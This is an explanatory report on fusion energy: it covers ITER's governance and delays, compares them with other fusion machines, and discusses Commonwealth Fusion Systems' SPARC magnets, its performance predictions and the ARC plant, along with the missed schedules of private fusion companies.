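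The United States caused some of the delay. The government planned to spend a flat $225 million a year so that ITER would not crowd out the rest of its fusion research, and for 2015 the Department of Energy requested only $150 million. Officials told GAO that the flat funding left gaps between designing and manufacturing some systems, raised their total cost and would probably make some deliveries late. Annual budgets hamper national projects too, but ITER depends on seven members' budgets, and crews can't complete the machine until the slowest member has delivered.

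The members' worst mistake may have been dividing up the work before the design was ready. When American officials signed the treaty in 2006, they understood that the design was 80–90% complete. They later concluded that it had been about 40% complete, and an international review in 2007 called for extensive changes. IFPiLM's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER* reports that a separate American review in 2013 still put the figure at only 55%.

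ITER had an unfinished design, which is normal for a first machine of its kind, and a slow procedure for changing it. The procedure would have done little harm if the design had been finished, but engineers had to correct the design after contracts and national shares already existed, so they had to take correction after correction through the steps above. In June 2013, disputes over the design stopped work on the foundations of the tokamak building for eight months.

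### The reforms, and whether they worked

Bigot took the job on condition that he would have authority over the whole project. The council agreed that the director-general could make technical and financial decisions for all of it, as Bigot explained in ITER Organization's *An interview with ITER Director-General Bernard Bigot*. A new executive project board brought the central managers and the agency heads together at least once a month. If an agency head still disagreed with the director-general, the council was to settle the matter quickly.

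Teams of 20 to 50 people from the central staff and the agencies took over technical problems. The members also agreed to a reserve fund, so that necessary changes no longer had to wait while they argued about the cost. Another reform, according to Bigot (2015), was to complete and stabilise the design of critical components, which reduced the number of changes needed.

The parties did not amend the treaty. Iotti had called an amendment "impractical and virtually impossible" because all seven would have to ratify it. Members still contribute in kind, and any member can still block a larger budget. In April 2016, an independent panel supported ITER's revised schedule but objected to its cost (Clery 2016, *Panel backs ITER fusion project's new schedule, but balks at cost*).

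The project's official plans allow a rough test of the reforms. Between the 2010 and 2016 plans, which were a little over six years apart, the date for D–T operation slipped by eight years. Between the 2016 and 2024 plans, about seven and a half years apart, it slipped by four. The rate of slippage therefore fell from roughly 15 months a year to six. This fits the view that governance mattered, but it exaggerates the effect of the reforms, because much of the eight-year slip came from earlier delays that managers had kept out of the official schedule.

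More recent progress supports the same conclusion. Barabaschi reports that crews have cut the time needed to assemble and install a vessel module from 18 months to 6.5, while the treaty and the seven members have stayed the same. Practice and a second set of lifting equipment explain some of the improvement. It probably also helps that the ITER Organization is responsible for on-site assembly and hires the contractors itself. Assembly is the part of ITER most like a normal project, because one organisation is in charge of both the plan and the people carrying it out.

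Funding remains a weak point that a director-general with more authority can't fix. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports a warning from the European Court of Auditors that Euratom may be unable to sustain Europe's much higher contributions.

### Defects, the regulator and the pandemic

The causes of the latest slip look different from those of 2013. In the *2023 ITER Annual Report*, the council's chair blames disrupted supply chains during the pandemic, the difficulty of making parts for the first time, assembly problems, and defective components.

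Engineers identified two defects in late 2022, about two and a half years after assembly began, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before DD operations in 2035*. The edges of some vacuum vessel sectors had the wrong shape, so welding machines could not join them properly. The cooling pipes on the thermal shield, a silver-coated layer that keeps heat away from the cold magnets, were also cracking. Chloride left near the welds had corroded the stressed steel.

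To repair the sectors, welders added metal to the edges by hand, and machinists cut it back to the right shape with portable milling machines developed for the job. On the thermal shields, crews couldn't remove the cracks, so they replaced all the cooling pipes and ground two millimetres off the panels near the welds to get rid of the chloride. Crews resumed preparing modules for the pit in September 2024, after a break of nearly two years. The break was about half as long as the four-year delay to D–T operation between the last two plans, though other work continued during the repairs.

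Governance probably played a minor part in these defects. By mid-2025 crews had repaired four sectors and were working on two more. South Korea made only four, so at least two of the six came from Europe. Two manufacturers on different continents had trouble with the same edges, which suggests the shape was very hard to make. Corroded pipes are an ordinary manufacturing failure. But the treaty made the director-general responsible for the quality of parts that others had bought. Because the ITER Organization was not paying for the parts, it could not withhold payment for a bad one as an ordinary customer could.

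In January 2022, before the repairs began, the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER start welding the vessel. It wanted better answers about the fit of the sectors, radiation protection and whether the structure under the tokamak could carry the weight of the shielding. Michel Claessens, a former head of communications at ITER and now one of its critics, alleged in the *Claessens Report* (2022) that serious mismanagement caused the project's problems. Barabaschi, speaking for management, says ITER has since restored the regulator's trust and proposed to prove the plant's safety in stages.

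A wholly French project would have faced the same regulator, because the treaty makes ITER follow French safety law. Under the consortium, however, the organisation that had to satisfy the regulator was not the one that had ordered the parts, and some of the factories were in countries with different nuclear rules. The difficulty of getting French approval was also foreseeable. The American reviewers had warned in 2013 that their own project office was underestimating it.

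The delays from the regulator's refusal and from the repairs overlap, because even with permission, crews could not have welded sectors whose edges were the wrong shape. The refusal will add to the delay only if ITER still lacks permission when the sectors are ready, which should now be in 2027. As of 2025, the project had submitted one of the two safety files that the regulator needs and planned to submit the other, on the vessel, in 2026.

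The pandemic would have delayed any builder, but ITER was more exposed than most to factory closures and travel bans because its parts came from three continents. The pandemic accounts for little of the rise in Europe's costs, however.

### How other large fusion machines fared

If governments slow a project down simply by sharing it, national projects should finish closer to their planned dates. The table compares ITER with four machines. The ratio is the time each took, from approval or the start of construction to first operation, divided by the time its builders originally expected. The costs don't all cover the same things, so they can be compared only within a row.

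| Machine | Who built it, and how they paid | Start | Planned first operation | Actual first operation | Ratio | Cost, planned and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JET | European consortium; cash | 1978 | 1983 | June 1983 | 1.0 | about 200 million European units of account, close to budget |
| JT-60SA | EU and Japan; mostly in kind | 2007 | 2016 | October 2023 | 1.8 | no single figure, because most payments were in kind |
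| Wendelstein 7-X | Germany, with some EU money; cash | 1996 | 2006 | December 2015 | 1.9 | about €500 million; €1.06 billion with staff and running costs |
| National Ignition Facility | United States; cash | 1997 | 2002 | 2009 | 2.4 | about $2.1 billion; about $3.5 billion |
| ITER | Seven members; mostly in kind | 2006 | 2016 | 2034 (current plan) | 2.8 | no agreed total |

Wendelstein 7-X was funded mainly by one government and was still nine years late. It needed 70 superconducting coils, 50 of them twisted into shapes that no factory had made before. Many coils failed their tests and went back for repair, and the project was nearly cancelled in 2003 before managers reorganised it. The delay roughly doubled staff costs.

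The problems at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) resembled ITER's 2013 problems even more closely, although one government department owned NIF and one laboratory ran it. Managers underestimated the difficulty of assembling the laser in extremely clean conditions. In June 1999 the US energy secretary announced that NIF was on schedule and within budget, and three months later he complained that officials had hidden large overruns. Congress's auditors blamed poor management and weak oversight. Iotti, too, named NIF as an example of the overruns that almost always affect a first machine of its kind.

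JET shows that several governments can build a large tokamak on time. European ministers created a joint company for it by a decision of 30 May 1978 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2007), and the machine produced its first plasma five years later. Its members contributed cash instead of parts, with Euratom paying about 80% of the cost, Britain's atomic energy authority 10% and the other partners the rest. A central team that had already designed the machine bought the components from companies across Europe, so it could order changes and pay for them.

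JET's designers finished their proposal in 1975, but governments then argued for two years about where to build it. That delay doesn't appear in the ratio because it came before the official start. ITER's members had a similar quarrel before 2006. JET was also late with its most demanding work. The joint company was originally meant to last until 1990 and end with D–T experiments, but JET first used a little tritium in November 1991 and held its first full D–T campaign in 1997.

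Europe and Japan, the only two partners in JT-60SA, supplied it mostly in kind, and it was seven years late. More than two of those years followed a single failure in March 2021, when poor insulation on a magnet connection caused an electrical discharge during testing. Any builder might have had such a defect. In-kind procurement worked better for JT-60SA than for ITER, perhaps because two partners have fewer boundaries between them than seven, and because Japan both owned the site and assembled the machine.

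These cases show that being multinational does not by itself determine whether a project is late. JET was on time, and two national projects, Wendelstein 7-X and NIF, were late. The cause could still be narrower: in-kind contributions and the lack of a single buyer with the authority to order changes. The only multinational project in the table that avoided both problems was on time.

A comparison of five machines can't prove even that. JET had ordinary copper coils, while ITER, JT-60SA and Wendelstein 7-X all have superconducting ones, so JET may have been finished on time because it was easier to build. NIF is a laser and shares little with a tokamak except novelty and size. JET's partners were neighbours that already shared Euratom's budget and institutions, while ITER's include China, Russia and the United States, which are outside Euratom. The table also leaves out cancelled projects,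 which makes national projects look better than they are. The US Department of Energy, for example, cancelled NCSX, a stellarator at Princeton, in 2008 after its costs had risen far above the plan.

Consortium governance may have kept ITER alive. A member that withdraws must still deliver its full share of the construction, so leaving saves little money, and Europe, as the host, is not allowed to leave. The United States stayed in ITER after Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the American share, threatened in 2014 to cut off the money.

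These ratios give a rough estimate of how much delay governance might explain. If ITER had overrun its original ten-year plan by the same proportion as Wendelstein 7-X or NIF, it would have started between about 2025 and 2030. It is now due to start in 2034, which leaves four to nine of the eighteen years of delay for governance and everything else peculiar to ITER. But D–T operation is a fairer milestone, because the 2034 machine will be much more complete than the one in the early plans. The members originally expected D–T operation about 16 years after signing the treaty and now expect it in 2039, after 33 years. That ratio of about 2.1 is between those of the two national machines, so by this measure ITER has no unusual delay for governance to explain, unless the 2039 date slips as well.

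## Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the SPARC high-field tokamak

ITER's designers had to build a large machine because they couldn't get much stronger magnets. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018, has stronger magnets and is now assembling a smaller machine, SPARC, in Devens, Massachusetts. SPARC's radius is less than a third of ITER's. If its designers are right, it will match ITER's gain with about one fortieth of the plasma volume.

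### What a stronger field buys

A stronger field can hold a plasma at higher pressure, which raises the fusion power. Physicists express the plasma's pressure as a fraction, β (beta), of the pressure of the magnetic field. At a given temperature, the power P from a volume V in a field of strength B then follows

$$\frac{P}{V} \propto \beta^2 B^4.$$

If β stays the same, the power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field. SPARC's field is 12.2 tesla at the middle of the plasma and ITER's is 5.3, so the advantage is

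$$\left(\frac{12.2}{5.3}\right)^4 \approx 28.$$

SPARC's plasma fills about 20 cubic metres, and ITER's is about 41 times larger, at about 830. Multiplying ITER's 500 megawatts by 28 and dividing by 41 gives about 340 megawatts.

The design figure is only 140 megawatts because SPARC's designers assume a lower β. Creely, Greenwald and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the SPARC tokamak*, use a β of 0.012, about half of ITER's planned value of roughly 0.025. Power depends on the square of β, so this alone would cut the 340 megawatts to about 80. The designers' figure is higher partly because most of the fusion happens in the centre of the plasma, and they expect a more sharply peaked plasma, with a centre 2.5 times as hot as the average and about 1.3 times as dense.

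The designers deliberately chose a low β, the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure. A plasma becomes unstable when β is too high, and SPARC would use part of its strong field to stay well below that limit. Creely and colleagues calculate that a denser plasma could produce more than 250 megawatts at a Q of about 10, but its neutrons would probably heat the magnets too much.

High power in a small space doesn't guarantee a high gain, because the plasma must also hold its heat. ITER's designers expect an energy-confinement time of nearly four seconds, about five times SPARC's. SPARC makes up for much of the difference with a plasma about three times as dense as ITER's, which its strong magnetic field allows.

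Physicists understood these advantages long before HTS magnets existed. From the 1980s on, they designed several compact machines with very strong copper magnets, but governments never built them. Copper coils consume so much electricity that a power plant using them could hardly make a profit.

### Magnets wound from tape

In fusion magnets, niobium-titanium works up to about 9 tesla and ITER's niobium-tin up to about 13. SPARC's main coils have to withstand a peak field of 23 tesla. CFS therefore uses a high-temperature superconductor called REBCO (rare-earth barium copper oxide), which manufacturers deposit as a thin crystalline film on a flat metal ribbon. Brandon Sorbom, CFS's chief science officer, explains in *Qualification, Fabrication, and Commissioning of High-Temperature Superconducting Magnets for Compact Fusion* that for decades nobody could grow good crystal in long lengths.

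REBCO also works at higher temperatures. ITER's coils run at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, where metals can absorb very little heat before their temperature jumps. SPARC's main coils will run at 8 to 17 degrees above absolute zero and can absorb more. This helps because a small machine has little room for shielding, so neutrons will heat the magnets.

SPARC has 18 of these main coils, which are D-shaped and stand around the ring. Machinists cut a spiral groove into one side of a steel plate and cooling channels into the other. Workers then lay a stack of tapes in the groove and fill it with solder. The finished plate is called a pancake, and each coil's winding is made of 16 pancakes bolted together. A thick steel case holds the winding against the magnetic forces and contains the high-pressure helium that cools it.

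Unlike most magnets, these coils have no insulation between neighbouring turns of the conductor, so if a length of tape is faulty or too warm, the current can flow around it through the solder and steel. The builders also avoid the long heat treatment that niobium-tin needs and the epoxy that usually holds a winding together. They can take a coil apart for repair.

The disadvantage is that current leaks between the turns whenever the field changes, so these coils take hours or days to charge. The 18 main coils can charge this slowly because their field stays constant, but the central solenoid and the ring-shaped coils that position the plasma have to change their fields within seconds. These 14 magnets use an insulated cable about 2.5 centimetres thick. Stacks of tape twist around a cooling tube within the cable's copper core, and a steel jacket encloses the core (Adams, Salazar and colleagues,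 2025, *Qualification Testing of SPARC’s Poloidal Field Magnets*).

Every superconducting magnet needs protection against a quench, in which a spot that gets too warm stops superconducting and the current heats it further. The heat can spread until it destroys the magnet. In an insulated magnet, electronics detect the voltage across the warm spot and divert the current into a large external resistor. An uninsulated coil can't release its energy that way, so it has to absorb all of it. MIT and CFS hoped that their main coils would do so safely by spreading the heat evenly through the winding.

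### The 2021 test and the burned coil

Before building SPARC, the two partners built a smaller version of one main coil. *The SPARC Toroidal Field Model Coil Program* (Hartwig, Vieira and colleagues, 2023) describes a project with a fixed three-year schedule and a start-up's limited money. The engineers developed the insulated and uninsulated designs side by side for a year, and the uninsulated one was chosen at a review in June 2019. They picked suppliers mainly for speed, even where others were cheaper. No existing laboratory could test the coil in time, so they built their own test facility at MIT in under two years. The pandemic stopped nearly all work on site for two months in 2020, and testing began in August 2021, two months after the deadline.

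The coil weighed ten tonnes and contained 270 kilometres of tape. It took about 65 hours to charge and reached 20.1 tesla at a current of 40,500 amperes. The steel case withstood a stress of almost one gigapascal, roughly ten thousand times atmospheric pressure. MIT News' *MIT-designed project achieves major advance toward fusion energy* called the magnet "full-scale", but according to Hartwig and colleagues it was about 55% the size of a SPARC coil. It still matched the SPARC coil in most of the ways that matter for the conductor, including the sideways force on the tape.

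In October 2021 the team deliberately caused the worst fault it could think of. With the coil carrying about 31,500 amperes and the helium cooling switched off, operators opened the circuit and left it open. The current leaked across the turns and warmed the coil for about 110 seconds before it quenched. The quench spread from turn to turn within about three seconds, as the designers had intended.

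The heat spread unevenly, however. The field was strongest in the tight corners of the D, so the tape there had the least spare capacity. Those spots stopped superconducting first and burned before the rest of the winding could absorb its share of the energy. LaBombard (2024), in *Are REBCO NI Magnets Really Self-protected?*, reports burns through seven neighbouring pancakes and melted solder in others. Five of the 16 pancakes were unharmed, and the team found no loss of performance when it retested them.

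Hartwig and colleagues point out that they had designed this coil to reach 20 tesla and had not tried to make it resist a quench. Several of their computer models had predicted the burn, but the models' results differed, so the team ran the test. The coil also withstood the fault for nearly two minutes before it quenched. Still, the test showed that a large coil of this kind would not protect itself, contrary to earlier hopes. LaBombard, who works at MIT, had seen small coils survive the same treatment, but they stored about a hundredth as much energy per kilogram of conductor.

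SPARC's coils are harder to protect than the test coil that burned. The test coil held about 67 megajoules when the operators broke the circuit. A SPARC coil will hold 316 megajoules, about three times as much per kilogram of winding. LaBombard lists the changes the designers have made since. The coils will run further from the point where they quench, and the equipment around them will be more reliable. Operators will also be able to trigger a quench throughout a coil on demand, which should heat the winding more evenly.

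CFS tests each finished magnet at its operating temperature and current before installing it. This catches manufacturing defects but doesn't necessarily show how a coil behaves in a fault. A failure inside the finished machine would be very costly because the coils are enclosed by other parts and would be difficult or impossible to replace.

### The 2024 solenoid test

The 2021 test persuaded investors to pay for SPARC, but Adams and colleagues write that it "didn't retire all magnet risks." It did not test the fast-changing fields that the central solenoid depends on. CFS and MIT therefore built a second model coil from 40 turns of the insulated cable and tested it in 2024. Sorbom reports that the coil carried 50,000 amperes at 20 degrees above absolute zero and that its field changed at 4 tesla per second.

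The protection system also worked. *A Voltage-Based Quench Detection and Fast Discharge System for High-Temperature Superconductor Devices* (Golfinopoulos, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitored 50 voltages at once. In deliberate quenches at more than 30,000 amperes, it responded within about 0.3 seconds to a signal of 0.008 volts and sent the coil's energy into external resistors. The coil reached its 4 tesla per second during such a discharge.

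CFS rates the cable for somewhat harsher conditions in SPARC, with a field of 25 tesla and a ramp rate of 5 tesla per second. The solenoid also carries a heavy mechanical load, because SPARC's 18 main coils press inwards against it. *Strain and Axial Displacement Measurements in the SPARC Central Solenoid Model Coil* (2025) puts the average pressure on the solenoid's insulation at about 300 megapascals, or 3,000 atmospheres. The complete solenoid will first operate under the field, pulses and pressure together inside SPARC.

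### How the designers predict Q

The basic prediction comes from experience with older tokamaks. Physicists have collected measurements from thousands of plasmas and fitted a formula to the energy-confinement time $\tau$. Leaving out the factors for the plasma's shape and the mass of its ions, it is

$$\tau \propto H\, I^{0.93} B^{0.15} n^{0.41} P^{-0.69} R^{1.97},$$

where $I$ is the current in the plasma, $n$ its density, $P$ the power leaking out through its edge and $R$ the radius of the ring. $H$ measures how well a particular plasma does compared with the average, which is 1.

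The field has a small exponent but a large effect through the current, because a stronger field keeps a larger current stable. SPARC is designed for 8.7 million amperes, while EAST, which is nearly as large, is designed for one million. The negative exponent on $P$ means a plasma retains heat less well the harder it is heated.

Creely and colleagues use this formula, with assumptions about the plasma's purity and how sharply it peaks in the centre, to calculate how much outside heating would keep the plasma at a steady temperature. In the best case, it would take 12.8 megawatts, about half of what SPARC's heaters can deliver. Dividing the 140 megawatts of fusion power by 12.8 gives a Q of 11. The table shows how the prediction changes with the assumptions. L-mode is the ordinary state of a tokamak plasma, which holds heat less well than H-mode.

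| Case | Field | Fusion power | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-mode, standard assumptions | 12.2 tesla | 140 MW | 11 |
| H-mode, calculated from models of turbulence | 12.2 tesla | not given | about 9 |
| H-mode, density the same throughout the plasma | 12.2 tesla | not given | about 4 |
| H-mode, confinement 30% worse (H = 0.7) | 12.2 tesla | not given | above 2 |
| L-mode | 12.2 tesla | 55 MW | 2.2 |
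| H-mode, reduced field | 8 tesla | 17 MW | 1.6 |

A 30% drop in confinement can cut Q by much more than 30% because SPARC's plasma would mostly heat itself. At Q = 11, alpha particles supply up to 69% of the heat. If the plasma loses heat faster, it cools, produces fewer alpha particles and cools further. Operators then have to add outside heating, which raises the denominator of Q and also worsens confinement.

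This is why the formal goal is only Q above 2. The designers calculate that SPARC would still exceed 2 if its confinement were two standard deviations below the average in the database. If the scatter followed a bell curve, only about one plasma in 40 would do worse. A Q of 2 is also far enough above 1 that measurement errors couldn't cast doubt on the result.

The odds of one in 40 reflect only the scatter among existing machines, none of which had a plasma that mostly heated itself, and they leave out anything that might stop SPARC from running at full field. Creely and colleagues address the first concern in much the way that engineers test a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. A plasma's behaviour depends largely on a few ratios, such as β, and 25 plasmas at JET had nearly the same ratios as SPARC's would. ITER is further than SPARC from past experiments in several of these ratios. Creely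 and colleagues concede that the comparison does not cover alpha particles, because JET never had enough of them to test how they behave in the numbers expected in SPARC.

Muraca, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) have since tested the prediction with newer models in *Integrated Modeling of SPARC H-mode Scenarios*. They varied the amount of tungsten in the plasma, the mixture of deuterium and tritium, and two conditions in the pedestal, the narrow layer at the edge of an H-mode plasma where the pressure rises steeply. The two pedestal conditions, its pressure and the ratio of ion to electron temperature, affected Q the most. This makes a precise forecast difficult, since the pedestal is hard to predict in a new machine. But they found that SPARC could exceed Q = 1 at only 8 tesla if little tungsten got into the plasma.

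### What a small machine gives up

A compact machine concentrates its waste heat. In SPARC's best case, about 29 megawatts would escape through the edge of the plasma and follow the magnetic field to the divertor, the armoured exhaust region at the top and bottom of the vessel. The heat would travel in a layer that may be only 0.2 millimetres thick. Creely and colleagues estimate a peak of about 10 gigawatts per square metre along the field lines, which is more than 150 times the intensity at the surface of the Sun and too much for any material to face directly.

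The designers reduce the load in two ways. The field lines meet the armour at a shallow angle, which spreads the heat over a larger area, and operators will sweep the point of contact back and forth so that no spot is heated for long. Some simulations predict a considerably thicker layer in SPARC, which would make the problem easier. If the layer is thin, the armour should still last for a ten-second pulse, but a power plant could not rely on sweeping for months.

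SPARC is also more exposed to disruptions, in which the plasma collapses and its current dies within a fraction of a second. The collapse sends heat into the walls and exerts large magnetic forces on the vessel. SPARC will carry more than four times the current of other tokamaks its size, and its designers describe these loads as a special concern. They have strengthened the structure to withstand them, based on estimates from existing machines.

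SPARC can run at full power for only about ten seconds because the central solenoid uses most of its capacity to raise the plasma current to its full value, and the armour and magnets heat up throughout the pulse. That is still long enough for the current to settle into a steady pattern, which should take about five seconds at full strength.

SPARC can't make its own tritium because it has no room for a layer of lithium thick enough to breed it. The inner edge of the plasma is 1.28 metres from the central axis of the ring. By the rule that gave ITER's field, the point on the coils where the field is strongest is about 12.2 × 1.85 / 23 = 0.98 metres from the axis. This leaves about 30 centimetres for the vessel, its shielding and the coil's casing, compared with 1.4 metres in ITER. CFS will have to buy SPARC's tritium, and any power plant that follows will have to be larger.

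### How far to trust the predictions

CFS considers Q above 1 a comfortable target. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an article on the company's site (Shankland, 2026), Phil Snyder, who leads plasma physics at CFS, says a machine built for a Q of more than 10 should pass 1 without great trouble. His colleagues add that operators could exceed 1 either by running the magnets at full strength with the plasma in L-mode or by running them at reduced strength in H-mode.

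Having two routes helps because SPARC could reach Q = 1 without H-mode or without its full field. But the routes aren't fully independent, since both need working magnets, a wall that doesn't contaminate the plasma, and radio waves, which are SPARC's only outside heating. The L-mode case in the table uses 24.1 of the 25 megawatts available, leaving almost nothing in reserve if an antenna fails.

A sceptic could also object that most of these predictions come from people who are building SPARC or are paid by CFS. CFS funded the 2020 papers, although their authors included physicists from American national laboratories and European universities. TFTR's designers had aimed for a Q of about 1, but the machine reached only about 0.3. SPARC's designers can reply that they have four more decades of measurements and a margin that TFTR never had. They also used much the same methods as ITER's designers,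 so anyone who rejects their forecast on physics grounds should also doubt ITER's.

The dispute over the magnets has moved in the company's favour. Shankland quotes Sorbom as saying that early reviewers all expected SPARC to reach Q = 1 if CFS could make the magnets, and that "now it's pretty hard to say the magnets won't work." His claim is fair for normal operation, given two successful model coils and a production line, but less convincing for fault conditions.

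SPARC seems likely to exceed a Q of 1 if it runs for long at close to its full field. A Q of about 10 is much less certain because it needs good confinement, a good pedestal and a clean plasma all at once. The greatest threat to exceeding a Q of 1 is probably damage to a magnet or the wall that stops the machine for a year or more.

### Dates, hardware and money

When MIT and CFS launched the project in March 2018, they aimed for a working pilot power plant within 15 years. The 2020 papers gave a more detailed plan for SPARC, with three years of research and design followed by four years of construction and commissioning. They described this schedule as "intentionally aggressive", but noted that TFTR had taken seven years and JET nine.

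| Milestone | Early plan | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the model coil | June 2021 | done, August to October 2021 |
| SPARC starts operating | 2025 | about 2027 |
| Pilot plant supplies electricity | by 2033 | early 2030s |

SPARC is therefore about two years late. CFS still planned a first plasma in 2026 as recently as Sorbom's conference paper. Counted from the planned start of construction in 2021, the schedule has grown from four years to about six, a ratio of 1.5. Of the five machines compared earlier, only JET, at 1.0, has a better ratio, though SPARC's will get worse if it is delayed again.

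Private ownership doesn't explain all of this. SPARC has far fewer and smaller parts than ITER, and Sorbom lists lower "organizational complexity" among the benefits of a strong field. CFS can do without seven governments partly because its machine is small enough for one company to afford. But the model-coil programme did show that a single buyer can decide quickly. One review settled the choice between two magnet designs after a year of tests, while some of ITER's disputes over design changes lasted six years.

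SPARC's hardware is well advanced. CFS moved the first of the 18 main magnets, which weighs 24 tons, from its factory to the SPARC building in December 2025, according to the company's *CFS delivers its first fusion magnet*. By the end of August 2026 it had tested 13 of the 18, and one of its engineers told Shankland that they all performed almost identically. At that pace, CFS would test the last around the end of 2026. Crews must then finish assembling the machine, pump the air out of it, cool the magnets and test everything together. In August the company expected to start operating "in coming months", which is consistent with a first plasma in 2027 but leaves little time to fix a serious fault.

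Operators plan to begin with helium, ordinary hydrogen and deuterium, raising the power as they learn how the machine behaves, and to switch to tritium afterwards, so the first plasma will not be an attempt at Q = 1. The 2020 papers contain no estimate of how long this will take. JET first used tritium eight years after its first plasma, but CFS has good reason to go faster and a much narrower goal.

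CFS has raised more money than any other fusion company. Its latest round, $1 billion in August 2026, brought the total to $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital that fusion companies have raised, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). The largest round, $1.8 billion, followed the successful magnet test in 2021. The total is less than a sixth of what Europe alone expects to spend on its share of ITER. The $4 billion also has to cover the magnet factory and early work on a power plant, so SPARC must be costing less than that.

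The company's orders have changed the market for HTS tape. Hartwig and colleagues report that the tape's average price per metre fell by almost 40% between early 2018 and mid-2021. SPARC's 18 main coils need 270 kilometres of tape each, or nearly 5,000 kilometres in total, and CFS expected to buy up to 10,000 kilometres for the whole machine.

### ARC, the power plant on paper

CFS wants SPARC to lead directly to ARC, a power plant that would send about 400 megawatts of electricity to the regional grid from a site in Chesterfield County, Virginia. It has applied for the grid connection. In June 2026 the *Journal of Plasma Physics* published five papers on ARC's physics. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS’ ARC fusion power plant* presents them as support for the design. Power Magazine counts 58 authors, most of them at universities, and lists among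 the subjects exhaust heat and disruptions, the two problems that a compact machine makes worse.

The papers make ARC a more serious proposal, but their predictions depend on SPARC performing roughly as expected. The design is also still changing. A September 2025 CFS slide, in the talk by Adams and colleagues, gave ARC's output as 200 megawatts, half the present figure.

ARC would have to do much that SPARC can't test. To deliver 400 megawatts of electricity, a plant that converts 40% of its heat needs at least 1,000 megawatts of heat, about seven times SPARC's best predicted fusion power. ARC would have to produce that heat for most of the year rather than in SPARC's ten-second pulses. Its walls must survive years of neutron bombardment, and it must breed its own tritium.

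In 2025 Google agreed to buy 200 megawatts of ARC's output, and the Italian energy company Eni signed a purchase agreement worth more than $1 billion. These contracts show that buyers want the electricity if the plant works. But both companies were already investors in CFS, so the contracts are weaker evidence of outside confidence than they would be from companies with no stake in it.

The delay to SPARC has also cut the time between its first operation and the 2033 deadline for ARC, the pilot plant, from about eight years in the early plans to about six. If ARC takes as long to build as SPARC has, CFS would have to start construction in 2027 to finish by 2033. It would then be ordering major parts before it knew whether SPARC could reach a Q of 10, or perhaps even 1.

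## Other private fusion companies and their missed or pending dates

CFS has more money than any other fusion company and is building a kind of machine that public laboratories have studied for decades, so its two-year delay is a poor guide to private companies in general. Helion, TAE Technologies, General Fusion and Tokamak Energy are a better guide, because each has worked on fusion for more than a decade and has announced dates that it later missed or moved.

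| Company | Target, and the year it was set | Promised for | Outcome or present target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | Net energy gain (2014) | about 2017 | not demonstrated |
| Helion | Net electricity from its Polaris machine (2021) | 2024 | not demonstrated; Helion has dropped the word "net" |
| Helion | 50 MW of electricity for Microsoft (2023) | 2029 | end of 2030 |
| TAE Technologies | Commercial fusion (2019) | about 2024 | first power in 2031 |
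| General Fusion | Demonstration plant in England (2021) | 2025 | not built; first power plant in the mid-2030s |
| Tokamak Energy | Plasma at 100 million degrees (2017) | 2018 | reached in 2022 |
| Tokamak Energy | Electricity to the grid (2017) | 2030 | pilot plant in the 2030s |

The companies have reached high temperatures, sometimes late, but none has met a target for energy output. Their delays are about as long as those of public projects. TAE's five-year schedule has stretched to twelve years, 2.4 times its original length, which is the same ratio as the National Ignition Facility's. Helion allowed about three years to get net electricity from Polaris and has now spent five.

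### TAE, General Fusion and Tokamak Energy

TAE Technologies, a Californian company founded in 1998, uses a field-reversed configuration (FRC), a plasma shaped like a thick smoke ring. Electric currents inside the plasma make much of the magnetic field that holds it together, and beams of fast neutral atoms start and sustain it. TAE eventually wants to fuse ordinary hydrogen with boron, which releases very few neutrons but needs temperatures of more than a billion degrees. Wurzel and Hsu credit its C-2W machine with the first FRC whose electrons reached about 1 keV, or 12 million degrees. The energy-confinement time was about 2 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of JET's. In December 2025 TAE agreed to merge with Trump Media & Technology Group, and they announced plans for a 50-megawatt plant.

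General Fusion, in Canada, wants to inject plasma into a cavity in liquid metal and compress it by driving the metal inwards with pistons. The head of the industry's trade association compared this to a giant diesel engine, according to Science|Business. Compression heats the fuel only if it happens faster than heat leaks out. In the best of the company's early tests, compression took 139 microseconds, but the electrons lost their heat in about 50. Wurzel and Hsu report that the plasma became about 190 times denser while its electrons stayed at 200 eV, around 2 million degrees. A gas compressed that much without losing heat would have become about 33 times hotter (190^(2/3)).

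In 2023 General Fusion set aside its English plant in favour of a cheaper test machine in Canada, which was supposed to reach the conditions for breakeven by 2026. The company ran short of money in May 2025 and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

Tokamak Energy, in England, builds spherical tokamaks, in which the hole in the ring is so narrow that the plasma looks like a cored apple. This shape holds more plasma pressure for a given magnetic field but leaves little room in the middle for coils and shielding. The company's ST40 machine heated ions to 100 million degrees in 2022, and physicists published the measurements in a journal. Like CFS, the company develops HTS magnets, and Fusion for Energy counts both companies among the largest holders of fusion patents outside China.

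### How Helion hopes to manage with a low gain

Helion, near Seattle, has promised electricity earlier than almost anyone else. Helion's *FAQ & technical resources* describes each pulse as a sequence:

1. Magnets form an FRC at each end of a long tube.
2. More magnets fire the two plasmas at each other at about a million miles an hour, and they merge in the middle.
3. A rising magnetic field squeezes the merged plasma until it fuses.
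4. The hot plasma expands and pushes back against the field, which induces a current in the coils and recharges the capacitors that powered the pulse.

The last step replaces the boiler and turbine of an ordinary power plant. It also lowers the gain the machine needs, because the machine recovers most of the energy it uses for each pulse. Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* argues that a machine recovering 95% of its input could produce net electricity with a Q below 1.

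A simple energy balance shows why. Suppose the capacitors send out one unit of energy and fusion releases another $G$ units, of which charged particles carry a fraction $f$. The coils can't recover the uncharged neutrons' share. If the coils recover a fraction $\eta$ of the rest, the capacitors finish with more energy than they started with when

$$\eta\,(1 + fG) > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad G > \frac{1-\eta}{\eta f}.$$

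Helion plans to use deuterium and helium-3, a light form of helium, as fuel. The two fuse into charged particles, so $f$ is close to 1, and $G$ has to exceed only about 0.05 with 95% recovery or 0.18 with 85%. With D–T fuel, $f$ is one fifth, and the thresholds are 0.26 and 0.88 respectively.

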